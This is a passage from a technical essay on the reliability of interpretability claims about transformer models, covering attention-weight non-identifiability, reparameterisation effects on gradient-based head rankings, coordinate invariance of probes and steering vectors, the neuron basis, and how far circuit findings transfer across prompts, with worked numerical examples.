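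Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in both directions. Copying a component's activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying its activations from the corrupted run into the normal one tests whether disrupting the component breaks the behaviour. A component can pass the first test and fail the second if another path through the network can produce the behaviour without it.

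If an assumption fails, the researcher can often keep a narrower claim. Yavuz's experiment on capital cities rules out saying confidently that the 12 neurons store the answer "Paris", but it still supports the claim that the model's preference for the correct answer depends on those neurons being active.

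## Checking invariance: numbers that change when the model's behaviour does not

Even a narrow claim can rest on a number that the model's behaviour does not determine. One check is to hold an attention head's output constant and look for other attention weights that would have produced it. In long texts, such weights often exist. Another check is to rewrite the model's weights in a way that changes none of its answers and see whether the number changes. Attention weights stay the same under the usual ways of rewriting a head, but gradient sizes may change.

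### Other attention weights with the same output

The head with tokens A, B and C had weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, values of 0.1, 2 and −1, and an output of 0.37. Weights of 0.10, 0.42 and 0.48 give the same output:

0.10 × 0.1 + 0.42 × 2 + 0.48 × (−1) = 0.01 + 0.84 − 0.48 = 0.37

The original weights make A the most attended token, and the new ones make it C. To find every such alternative, add a change δⱼ to each weight. The output and the total weight both stay the same if

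Σⱼ δⱼvⱼ = 0  and  Σⱼ δⱼ = 0

The changes to the weights must be orthogonal to the values and sum to zero, and no weight may become negative. For this head, the two equations leave one free direction, (−30, 11, 19). Moving the weights along it can set A's weight anywhere from 0 to about 0.86 while the output stays at 0.37.

The example has this freedom because it uses only one coordinate of each value vector. In a real head the first equation has to hold for every coordinate, so n tokens and value vectors of length dᵥ give n unknowns and dᵥ + 1 equations. At least n − dᵥ − 1 directions remain free. Brunner, Liu and colleagues prove this in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) and apply it to BERT. BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers per head, so alternative weights must exist for any text of 66 or more tokens, and a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 free directions. Softmax weights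 are never exactly zero, so a small enough step in any free direction keeps them all positive. But if nearly all the weight is on one token, the step may have to be very small, because most directions would soon push some tiny weight below zero.

Brunner and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into two parts. One part lies in the null space of the values, where Σⱼ δⱼvⱼ = 0, so it adds nothing to the output. They call the other part effective attention, which may contain negative numbers and need not sum to 1. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) require the removed part to sum to zero as well, so their version, efficient attention, still sums to 1. All three rows below give an output of 0.37.

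| Version | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1 |
| Effective attention | 0.007 | 0.148 | −0.074 | 0.08 |
| Efficient attention | 0.333 | 0.335 | 0.332 | 1 |

Starting from 0.10, 0.42 and 0.48 instead gives the same second and third rows, so both versions solve the problem of uniqueness. They do so by discarding everything about the weights that can't be recovered from the head's output and value vectors, so either version can be computed from those without the weights. In the example, effective attention is proportional to the values, and efficient attention is almost equal across the tokens because 0.37 happens to be close to the plain average of the values. Neither shows that the head put 70 per cent of its weight on A, leaving little for B and C.

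Efficient attention can be negative, contrary to another of Naim and Asher's claims. With values of 0, 1 and 2 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the projection gives about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. Naim and Asher preferred efficient attention to effective attention mainly because they could treat it as a set of shares, which isn't possible when an entry is negative.

Effective attention is still useful for finding weights that don't matter to the output. On Wikipedia passages, Brunner and colleagues found that it matched BERT's raw attention exactly for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and that the correlation fell for longer texts. Effective attention lacked raw attention's large peak on the separator token in the middle layers and its sharp peaks on punctuation in layers 10 to 12. This fits with Kobayashi and colleagues, who found that the separator's value vectors are short. But like any attention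 sink, the separator still takes weight away from the other tokens.

### Which alternatives the head could produce

Brunner and colleagues looked only at how a head uses its weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the head also has to compute those weights from queries and keys. The table of scores for a text has one row per query and one column per key. If queries and keys have 64 numbers each, at most 64 rows can be independent, however long the text is. Alternative weights may therefore satisfy both equations above but require a table that no 64-number queries and keys could produce.

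To see how often this happens, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on IMDb film reviews and sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they used Brunner and colleagues' method to build 1,000 alternative sets of weights, then took logarithms to recover the scores the softmax would have needed to produce them. Every table of scores had more than 64 independent rows, so the head could not have produced any of the alternatives.

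They sampled alternatives at random, so they would probably have missed rare ones that the head can produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that the weights may still not be unique. But counting unknowns suggests that the weights can vary in far fewer than n − dᵥ − 1 dimensions without changing the output. If the keys and values stay fixed and only one query changes, there are 64 numbers to adjust and 64 output coordinates to preserve. In general, no small change to the query alone will leave the output unchanged.

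The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation involved a similar distinction. Jain and Wallace set alternative attention weights by hand, while Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted a trained model that would generate them. If any alternative weights give the same output, the output can't prove what the head attended to. But a claim about what this head could have attended to must also account for its queries and keys.

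Designers can also reduce the ambiguity. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried shorter keys, and value vectors of 512 numbers with the heads' outputs added together. With the longer value vectors, the weights stayed unique for IMDb reviews of up to about 380 tokens. Neither change generally reduced accuracy on ten text-classification datasets. On IMDb, the ordinary design scored higher with keys of a single number (88.4 per cent) than with keys of 64 (80.3 per cent). These were small models with one layer, so the result is weak evidence about whether a large language model could do without long keys.

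### How much of a word remains at its position

Even a unique attention weight applies to the vector at a position, and Brunner and colleagues measured how much that vector still depends on the word at that position. They ran 408 sentence pairs, averaging 58 tokens per pair, through BERT. For each position and layer, they computed the vector's sensitivity to a small change in each input token, then converted the sensitivities to shares of the total.

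The median share of a position's own token was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last. An equal share would be about 1.7 per cent, so the token's share was still far above average. But at 30 per cent of positions in the last two layers, another token had a larger share.

Brunner and colleagues could still recover the original tokens easily. They trained a linear map from last-layer vectors back to input embeddings, and with it they picked the correct token out of its text 93 per cent of the time. So a late-layer vector at the position of "waste" can identify the word even if it depends mostly on the rest of the review. Successful decoding is therefore only weak evidence that a weight on that position is a weight on the word.

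### Rewriting the weights

A reparameterisation is a change to a model's weights that leaves all its outputs the same. Attention heads allow a simple one. Multiply a head's query matrix by a positive number c, and divide its key matrix by c. Every score is unchanged, because

(cqᵢ) · (kⱼ / c) = qᵢ · kⱼ

The softmax receives the same scores, so the attention weights and everything the model computes from them stay the same. One can also multiply the value matrix W_V by c and divide the output matrix W_O by c. This changes the lengths of the value vectors vⱼ but not vⱼW_O. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length after W_O, so this rescaling doesn't affect their norm-weighted attention. It can change a comparison of raw value-vector lengths between two heads, because each head can have its own c.

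Gradients with respect to the weights change too. If c is 2, the query weights are twice as large, and a nudge of a given size makes half as much difference as before. The query gradient is therefore divided by c, and the key gradient is multiplied by c. Suppose that a researcher ranks heads by adding the squared lengths of their query and key gradients. One head has 9 for its queries and 1 for its keys, so it scores 10 and beats a head that scores 8. After rewriting it with c = 2, its score is

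9 / 2² + 1 × 2² = 2.25 + 4 = 6.25

and it loses, although no output has changed.

In general, squared gradient lengths of a and b give a score of a/c² + bc², which has a minimum of 2√(ab), or 6 here, and no maximum. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) uses this to prove that rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads without changing the model's function, as long as none of the gradients is zero and each head can be rescaled separately. To produce a given ranking, one rescales each head in turn until its score exceeds the previous head's. A ranking by raw gradient length therefore depends on how the heads are scaled as well as on the function.

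Some gradients avoid this problem. The gradient of the output with respect to the input embeddings depends only on the function the model computes from them, so the input-saliency scores that Bastings and Filippova recommend are unaffected. Michel and colleagues chose which heads to remove using the gradient with respect to a switch that multiplies a head's whole output, and this gradient is also unaffected.

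### Kim's audit

Kim also tested whether the problem affects decisions. The audit rewrites a trained model, checks that its predictions are the same, recomputes the gradients and compares the head rankings before and after. In 66 audits of single layers in classifiers for GLUE, a set of language tasks, the median overlap between the three top-ranked heads before and after was 1/3, so typically two of the three changed although the predictions did not. Two random choices of three heads from a layer of 12 would overlap by 1/4 on average.

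Such changes matter in practice when the numbers are used for pruning. In 14 further audits, Kim ranked all the heads of a classifier together and removed the lowest 15 per cent. The original and rewritten versions differed most in accuracy after pruning for an ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews. They gave identical predictions before pruning, and their lists of 22 heads to remove differed in only four. After pruning, the original version had an accuracy of 50.92 per cent, about what guessing would give, and the rewritten one had 94.84 per cent. The rewritten version did better by luck. Because this is the most extreme of the 14 cases, it doesn't show how bad the damage usually is.

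The results also depend on how strongly Kim rescaled the heads. In 324 audits of DistilBERT, the average top-three overlap was 0.787 after mild rescaling and 0.512 after strong rescaling. After pruning, even mild rescaling produced a gap of 17.89 percentage points on a paraphrase task, but less than one point on film reviews.

In ordinary trained models, the paired matrices are fairly close to equal in size. Kim found that equalizing them in eight public checkpoints would take scaling factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Applying the most extreme factor, 0.837, to the head that scored 10 changes its score to 13.5 if the queries are shrunk and 7.7 if the keys are. At 7.7, it would rank below a head that scores 8 but still above one that scores 3. I would therefore not treat the median overlap of 1/3 as an estimate of how many published rankings are wrong. The risk of a wrong ranking is greater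 when an earlier step has rescaled the weights. Some compression methods do this to make a model easier to store at low precision, and engineers may then use gradients to decide what else to remove.

Kim tested several remedies. The most direct is to ablate each head and record the change in output. This change must be the same for both versions because they compute the same thing with or without the head, and the top-three lists were identical in all 66 audits. Another method, which takes less compute, multiplies the length of the weights by the length of their gradient. If a query matrix has length 2 and its gradient has length 3, the product is 6. Doubling the matrix halves the gradient, so the product is 4 × 1.5, which is still 6. A third method balances each pair of matrices before computing any gradients. It also gave identical lists and selected the same heads for removal in all 14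 pruning audits.

Balancing is only a convention. Kim equalises the overall size of the two matrices, but equalising their largest entries might give another ranking. Kim also notes that removing the heads on which the two versions agree can still harm accuracy, so agreement doesn't make the choice of heads a good one.

These methods handle multiplication by a single number, but some parts of a model can be changed in many more ways without affecting its behaviour. LoRA, a common way to adapt a model, adds a product BA of two thin matrices to its weights. For any invertible matrix G, replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves BA unchanged, but can mix the columns of B as well as rescale them. Kim derives a gradient score that stays the same under all such changes. The score applies to the product as a whole and doesn't rank the columns, because many different sets of columns give the same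 function.

### Object, procedure, assertion and allowed changes

Suppose a researcher reports a "politeness direction" in a model's activations. This could mean a vector to add to the activations, a set of coefficients for detecting politeness, or a line through the origin. The researcher might have found it by subtracting the average activation on rude texts from the average on polite ones, or by some other method. They might claim that adding it makes replies more polite, or that it is nearly at right angles to a direction for honesty. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that each of these choices changes the claim. They want researchers to state the object, the procedure that produces it, the assertion about it, and which changes of coordinates only redescribe the same activations. Mathematicians call a collection of such changes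 a group if the changes can be combined and undone.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that language models represent concepts as directions. Yao and colleagues consider it a family of hypotheses that differ in the objects they involve and the coordinate changes they allow. For a claim to be well defined, they require that when the coordinates change, the procedure returns the same object in the new coordinates and the assertion stays true or stays false. The allowed changes must also include any that the architecture itself permits at the point where the model is read.

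Two methods that both return a direction can respond differently when the activations are stretched along an axis. The difference between two averages stretches with the activations and still connects the same two averages. Principal component analysis returns the direction in which the activations vary most. Stretching a different axis can make the activations vary most along that axis, so the method may return an unrelated direction.

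### Probes and steering vectors

Researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a steering vector v to an activation h, which becomes h + v. A linear probe uses its coefficients w to turn an activation into a score, w · h. Software stores v and w as lists of numbers of the same length, so researchers often compare them or use one in place of the other.

Suppose a steering vector and a probe are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. If we double the first coordinate of every activation, the steering vector has to become (2, 1) to make the same change as before, and the probe has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores. Their cosine falls to 0.8, but the score that the probe gives the steering vector is still 2, since 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. Weights and prices behave similarly when we switch from kilograms to grams, which multiplies the number for a weight by 1,000 and divides the price per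 unit by 1,000.

A probe and a steering vector change in the same way under rotations. If uniform scaling is also allowed, their directions still change in the same way, but their lengths don't. The cosine between them can therefore be meaningful as long as nothing stretches the space unevenly. Adding the probe's coefficients to the activations without rescaling the coefficients also requires a fixed scale. Yao and colleagues credit Li and colleagues' work on truthful answers with handling the scale properly, because it normalised the chosen direction and then multiplied it by how much the activations vary along it.

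The same vector can be used in two ways in one study. In their work on why chat models refuse harmful requests, Arditi and colleagues computed one difference between averages. They added it to the activations, where its length matters, and also removed the activations' component along it, where only its direction matters. Yao and colleagues accept both interventions but object that the conclusion, a single refusal direction, combines evidence about two different objects.

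### Which quantities survive which changes

Yao and colleagues sort common quantities by the largest set of transformations that leaves them unchanged. In the table, affine transformations include all similarities, and similarities include all isometries. Affine transformations preserve the dimension of a subspace, so similarities and isometries do too. Of the three, only isometries preserve distances.

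| Changes | Quantities that survive them |
|---|---|
| Affine: any invertible linear map, and a shift | Dimension of the space the centred activations span; dimension in which two subspaces overlap; canonical correlations (CCA) |
| Similarity: rotation or reflection, uniform scaling, and a shift | Cosine between two directions; main directions of variation; effective rank; nearest neighbours; linear CKA |
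| Isometry: rotation or reflection, and a shift | Lengths and distances; size of a steering intervention; reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder |
| Reordering and sign changes of an autoencoder's features | Penalty that keeps the feature activations sparse |

CCA and CKA compare two sets of activations, for example from two models. Effective rank estimates how many directions account for most of the variation. The cosines in the table are between directions, such as differences of averages. Adding the same vector to two raw activations changes the cosine between them, unless you subtract the mean first.

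Training a sparse autoencoder minimises the Euclidean distance between each activation and its reconstruction, so stretching the activations along one axis gives errors along that axis more weight. The autoencoder may then learn different features, even if the stretched network computes the same function.

A claim is stronger when it survives a larger set of changes, and the architecture determines the minimum set. Yao and colleagues point out that authors could make almost any claim pass by allowing very few changes, so passing alone means little.

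### Angles between keys

The cosine between two attention keys can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. For example, the query (1, 1) has scores of 2 and 0 with the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles and so have a cosine of 0. Doubling the first coordinate of every key and halving the first coordinate of every query turns the keys into (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the query into (0.5, 1). The scores are still 2 and 0, but the cosine between the keys is now 0.6. In ordinary attention, any invertible linear change to the keys leaves the scores the same if the queries change to match, so the model's function doesn't determine any angle or length in key space.

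Many language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. This limits how queries and keys can be transformed without changing the attention scores, because the two coordinates in a pair must now change together. Each pair can still have its own scale and rotation, so cosines between whole keys can still change.

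Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory in long texts by discarding stored keys with high cosine similarity to others. They don't dispute that it works. But a rewritten copy of the same model could give identical answers and lead KeyDiff to discard different tokens, so the cosines can't explain what the model itself treats as redundant. As a replacement they suggest

d(k₁, k₂)² = average over queries of (q · k₁ − q · k₂)²

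which is the average squared change in score if one key takes the other's place. For the single query above, it is (2 − 0)² = 4 in both versions. It measures how interchangeable two keys are for the queries the model actually produces, and the cosine matches that only under special conditions.

Rescaling queries and keys does not change the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust angles between residual-stream directions, but lengths are less reliable. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) points out that for any choice of one positive factor per layer, some network computes the same function with its residual stream multiplied by those factors, because the layers normalise the stream before they use it. This equivalent network would need a small addition to the architecture, since an ordinary transformer has no multiplier between layers, but the argument is still a reason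 not to compare raw lengths across layers. Mazaheri was studying when a concept becomes readable in the stream. Before running the experiments, Mazaheri excluded every measure that such rescaling would change. The main measure was the concept's rank among all the words in the vocabulary, taken after the model's final normalisation.

### Products of weight matrices

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by working with products. With the definitions of queries and keys, a head's score is

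sᵢⱼ = xᵢ(W_QW_Kᵀ)xⱼᵀ / √dₖ

so the query and key matrices affect the score only through W_QW_Kᵀ. This product stays the same under every matched change of queries and keys, and W_VW_O stays the same under every matched change of values and outputs. With rotary encoding there is one query-key product for each distance between two positions.

*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) builds a measure called ρ on these products. It compares the part of the product that varies with distance to the part that doesn't. A low ρ means the head can respond only weakly to position. Bento expected this of induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, ρ had a rank correlation of −0.55 to −0.74 with scores on a test for induction behaviour.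 The ten strongest induction heads always had low values of ρ, though many other heads did too. The measure describes what a head's weights allow, so a head with a high ρ may still ignore position on a given text.

Even ρ can change when the head's behaviour does not. Adding 10 to all the scores for one query leaves its attention weights unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores, but such a shift can change the product W_QW_Kᵀ and therefore ρ. Bento acknowledges this and argues that training discourages it by penalising large weights. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about training, whereas ρ's invariance to rescaling queries and keys follows from algebra.

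### The objection that there is only one set of weights

The angle between two keys in a released model is a fact about that model's weights, even if a hypothetical copy with the same behaviour has a different angle. Yao and colleagues agree, but they think the angle describes the weights together with the training that produced them, not the function the model computes. To claim anything more general, a researcher has to show that the angle is stable across random seeds and training runs.

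I find this answer convincing, and it leaves plenty of room for facts about particular weights. An engineer who uses KeyDiff to save memory only needs it to work on one set of weights. Training can also favour some equivalent versions of a model over others, which may be why Kim found public checkpoints close to balanced. If it does so reliably, a quantity that varies between equivalent models may still be predictable in practice. But the evidence for that has to come from comparing trained models, not from the function they compute.

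Rotating the whole residual stream need not change the model's behaviour, so none of its coordinates should be special. In trained models, however, Caples and Neuhaus note that some coordinates have much larger values than others. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier ruled out several causes and suspected Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. Such axes are evidence about training, even though the finished function doesn't depend on them.

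### Why neurons have fixed axes

Rotating the neurons, the individual hidden numbers in a feedforward network, does change what the network computes, and adjusting the next matrix can't undo the change. This is because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. For example, ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

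Reordering a model's neurons does not change its behaviour, and in many current models each neuron can also be rescaled. In these models a neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second factor. Doubling the weights behind the second factor and halving the neuron's output weights leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, as does reversing the sign of both. An activation of 5 therefore means little by itself, and comparing raw activations between neurons is unsafe. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. That product stays the same under these changes of scale and sign.

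A fixed axis need not correspond to a single concept. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers had largely abandoned them for learned dictionaries such as sparse autoencoders. In 2026 several groups reconsidered using neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and used neurons to trace circuits.

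Cammarata made the strongest claim in October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a Goodfire essay presented as a working hypothesis. Cammarata argues that the field misread its standard examples of tangled neurons. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, one neuron in an early image model was famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this to the pointed, V-shaped outline they share, and says the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90 per cent of these sides had one main function, roughly 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

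In an earlier project of Cammarata's at OpenAI, only about 2 per cent of neurons were judged readable. The commentator thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures measure different things, so they don't show a jump from 2 to 90 per cent. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that the essay defines "one job" too loosely and that several of its examples still mix meanings. Because the axes are fixed, a particular neuron is a well-defined thing to study, but deciding whether V-shaped outlines are one concept still takes judgement. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed the essay with a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable.

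Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Most earlier work described a neuron by the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also looked at what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when a prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, and an automatic description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, most of them related to that fact, so a readable neuron is rarely the only place where the model stores something.

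Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives a reason why neurons might be easier to interpret than the residual stream. The residual stream has to carry far more features than it has coordinates, so the features lie along directions that are only nearly at right angles. Linsefors argues that the same arrangement in the neurons would cause too much interference and is less necessary there. If this is right, a single coordinate of the residual stream is a poor unit of explanation, even when training has given it an unusually large value.

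## Bounding the scope: inputs, prompts, training runs and models

A coordinate of the residual stream can also look meaningful because of the texts a researcher happened to choose. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from Quora, Wikipedia and a collection of novels through the same BERT model. For each source, they listed the sentences with the highest values on coordinate 221 of the last layer (a "neuron" in their terms). The top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia sentences began with dates and described historical events, and the top sentences from the novels described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

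Joshi and colleagues use "transportability", a term from causal inference, to describe whether a result carries over to new conditions. At least eight conditions can change for a reading of an internal quantity.

| What changes | How to test it | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Input distribution | Repeat the reading on texts from other sources | The result for each source, before any average |
| Prompt form | Keep the task and change the wording or template | The share of templates on which it holds, and the worst one |
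| Position | Move the relevant item to another place in the prompt | The result at each position |
| Layer | Compute the same quantity at every layer | The whole curve, and how one chose the layer |
| Random seed | Retrain the model, or use public retrained copies | The number of runs in which the result appears |
| Checkpoint | Repeat on versions saved earlier and later in training | When the result appears and whether it lasts |
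| Model family | Repeat on models with other designs and training data | Every model tried, including failures |
| Output measure | Recompute the effect with another score | All the scores, not only the best |

Few studies can afford all eight tests. A researcher who skips one can still name the single condition under which the result was obtained.

### Other texts

Bolukbasi and colleagues took 624,712 sentences from four sources. Two people looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set was either random or contained the top sentences for one coordinate, and the two people didn't know which. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top sets and 14 per cent of the random ones. A coordinate had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Ranking sentences along random directions produced patterns just as often as ranking along coordinates, so a clear pattern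 was not evidence that a coordinate was special.

They explain this partly by the geometry of BERT's activations. Each source occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The ten sentences farthest out in almost any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, but they differ from source to source.

Some relations held more widely. For each coordinate and each of 915 common words, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as the coordinate's value rose. This was true of 23 to 30 per cent of the coordinate-word pairs within a single source, but only 1.9 per cent in all four sources, which is still far more than chance would give. A researcher with only one source cannot tell which pairs hold in all four.

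A simplified description of a model can also fit familiar inputs and fail on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to predict the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. They then simplified the models by keeping only the few directions in which the second layer's queries and keys varied most, as researchers often do before plotting them. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures from the training data. On new structures, it often disagreed with the original, which remained almost perfect.

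The directions they kept seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and to lose finer ones that matter for harder strings. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows a similar loss in another network. With two principal components, the network still identified an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until it had at least four.

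Simplification can make a model look better as well as worse. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, the simplified model slightly outperformed the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training. In larger models they trained on Java code, simplifying one attention head left 75 per cent of predictions on repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61 per cent in programming languages absent from the training data. More deeply nested Java caused no such drop. Their models were small and they simplified one component at a time, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to large language models. The test of running a simplified model on inputs unlike those used to build it does carry over.

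### Other wordings and positions

In circuit research, prompts usually come from a few templates. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the relation between question and answer. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. They scored each test so that 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's preference for the correct answer and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. To avoid counting noise as failure, they resampled each test set and ignored shortfalls within the range that resampling alone produced.

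Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. Changing an item's position was enough to cause a large drop in score. In one task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. A circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B with questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

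Mixing the variants in one dataset hides the problem. Rai and colleagues combined the box task with arithmetic in equal parts and searched for a single circuit. It scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, although the circuit found using arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes. Almost all of the combined circuit's connections came from the circuits found for the two tasks separately. A circuit can therefore have a high average score on a varied dataset even if it contains several mechanisms that each handle only part of the data.

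Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, doubt that researchers can find a complete circuit for a task, because nobody can list every template. In GPT-2 Small, their circuits for matching verbs to subjects fell into two groups according to the template, with almost no connections in common. But circuits with different connections may do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but they worked on one another's words, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers built to use two separate mechanisms.

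Transfer is therefore a better test of scope than overlap. The results of Rai and colleagues support this too, since the median overlap was nearly the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and pairs that transferred only one way (0.55). Their results also give reason to be less pessimistic than Wu, Tonin and Cevher, because all nine pairs in a sequence-completion task transferred both ways.

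A circuit's limited scope can help predict when a model will fail. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found circuits on sums written in numerals and checked whether models engaged them when the same sums were written in words. A model that did not engage the circuit almost always got the sum wrong. Engaging it did not guarantee a correct answer, so the method predicts failure better than success.

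### Moving a head's activation to another prompt

Testing a circuit on new prompts shows whether the same components matter there. A stronger claim is that a component carries a particular piece of information, such as "add these", that would have the same effect if moved to another prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this for attention heads in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, dates, clock times and properties of digits.

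Quirke distinguishes four kinds of evidence for a head's role:

| Evidence | Test | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the head's output to zero and measure the damage | The head matters for this behaviour |
| Decodability | Train a probe on its activations | Information about the task is readable there |
| Same-prompt repair | After zeroing the head, restore its original activations at some positions | The head's contribution is needed at those positions |
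| Cross-prompt transfer | Copy its activations into a prompt that asks for a different computation | The activations carry the computation |

In Qwen, zeroing a set of five heads on clock-time prompts lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which divides the probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of prompt was 0.486 nats. Probes could read the type of task from the selected heads. When the leading head alone was zeroed, restoring its activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring them over the answer repaired only 6%. These results could be taken to mean that the head specifies which operation the model should perform.

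Quirke then copied the head's activations from a prompt about adding hours into a matched prompt about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209. But the rise was 1.338 in a control where the source and target prompts required the same operation, so there was no new operation to transfer. Wrong answers in the right format also became more likely. The copied activations had carried something general about the source prompt. The head is in the model's first layer, where it takes token embeddings that contain no context yet as input, so it would be surprising if its output already determined which operation to perform.

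None of the heads or sets of heads in Quirke's main comparison passed the transfer test cleanly, although eight had passed the other three tests. In some cases the copied activations had almost no effect, and in others they had the wrong effect or no more effect than a control.

The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type. It also covered only attention heads, so feedforward networks or many components together could carry the operation. The method may also be unable to detect a transferable state even where one exists. Quirke ran two positive controls, tests on cases where the method should succeed, but these only partly address that possibility.

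In the first control, Quirke added a direction known to represent a task to Qwen's activations. On prompts that left the task open, the success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800, but on prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite task it stayed at zero. The second control used small transformers trained to add and subtract. One of three training runs developed a compact internal signal for the operation, and changing it made the model switch operations in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for the strongest random change. The other two runs developed no such signal, so they could not test the method. Neither control shows that the method would detect a signal carried by an attention head in a large model when the prompt asks for something else. Quirke therefore concludes that some of the four kinds of evidence can be present without the others, and leaves open whether a transferable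 state exists elsewhere.

### How many prompts

Quirke used 25 prompts of each type in the single-step tests. With so few, a success rate needs an interval. Suppose that patching a head changes the answer in 18 of 20 prompts. The observed rate is 90 per cent, but the rate over all prompts of that kind could be quite different. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval has as its lower end the rate p at which 18 or more successes would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time:

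190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.025

This gives p ≈ 0.68. The upper end is about 0.99, the rate at which 18 or fewer successes would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about 68 to 99 per cent, so a head reported to control the answer in nine cases out of ten could easily control it in only seven. With 180 successes in 200 prompts, the interval narrows to about 85 to 94 per cent.

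Intervals matter even more for null results. In a later experiment, Quirke added a direction for the operation to Qwen's activations on two-step sums and looked for the answer that the other operation would give. That answer appeared in 0 of 32 trials. The upper end of the interval solves (1 − p)³² = 0.025, which gives 10.9 per cent. This rules out the 30 per cent effect Quirke had specified in advance, but not a much smaller one. If the true rate were 5 per cent, about one such experiment in five would still show no successes. For averages, such as a mean change in log-probability, a researcher can instead resample the prompts many times and report the range of the recomputed averages. Quirke gives no interval for the difference between 1.209 and 1.338, so a small transfer of addition on top of the general effect remains possible.

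A confidence interval computed over prompts reflects only the sampling variation within the source they were drawn from. If all 20 prompts share a template and differ only in the names, they provide 20 samples of names but only one of templates. Adding 180 more prompts with the same template narrows the interval but provides no evidence about whether the result holds for another template.

### Circuits as statistical estimates

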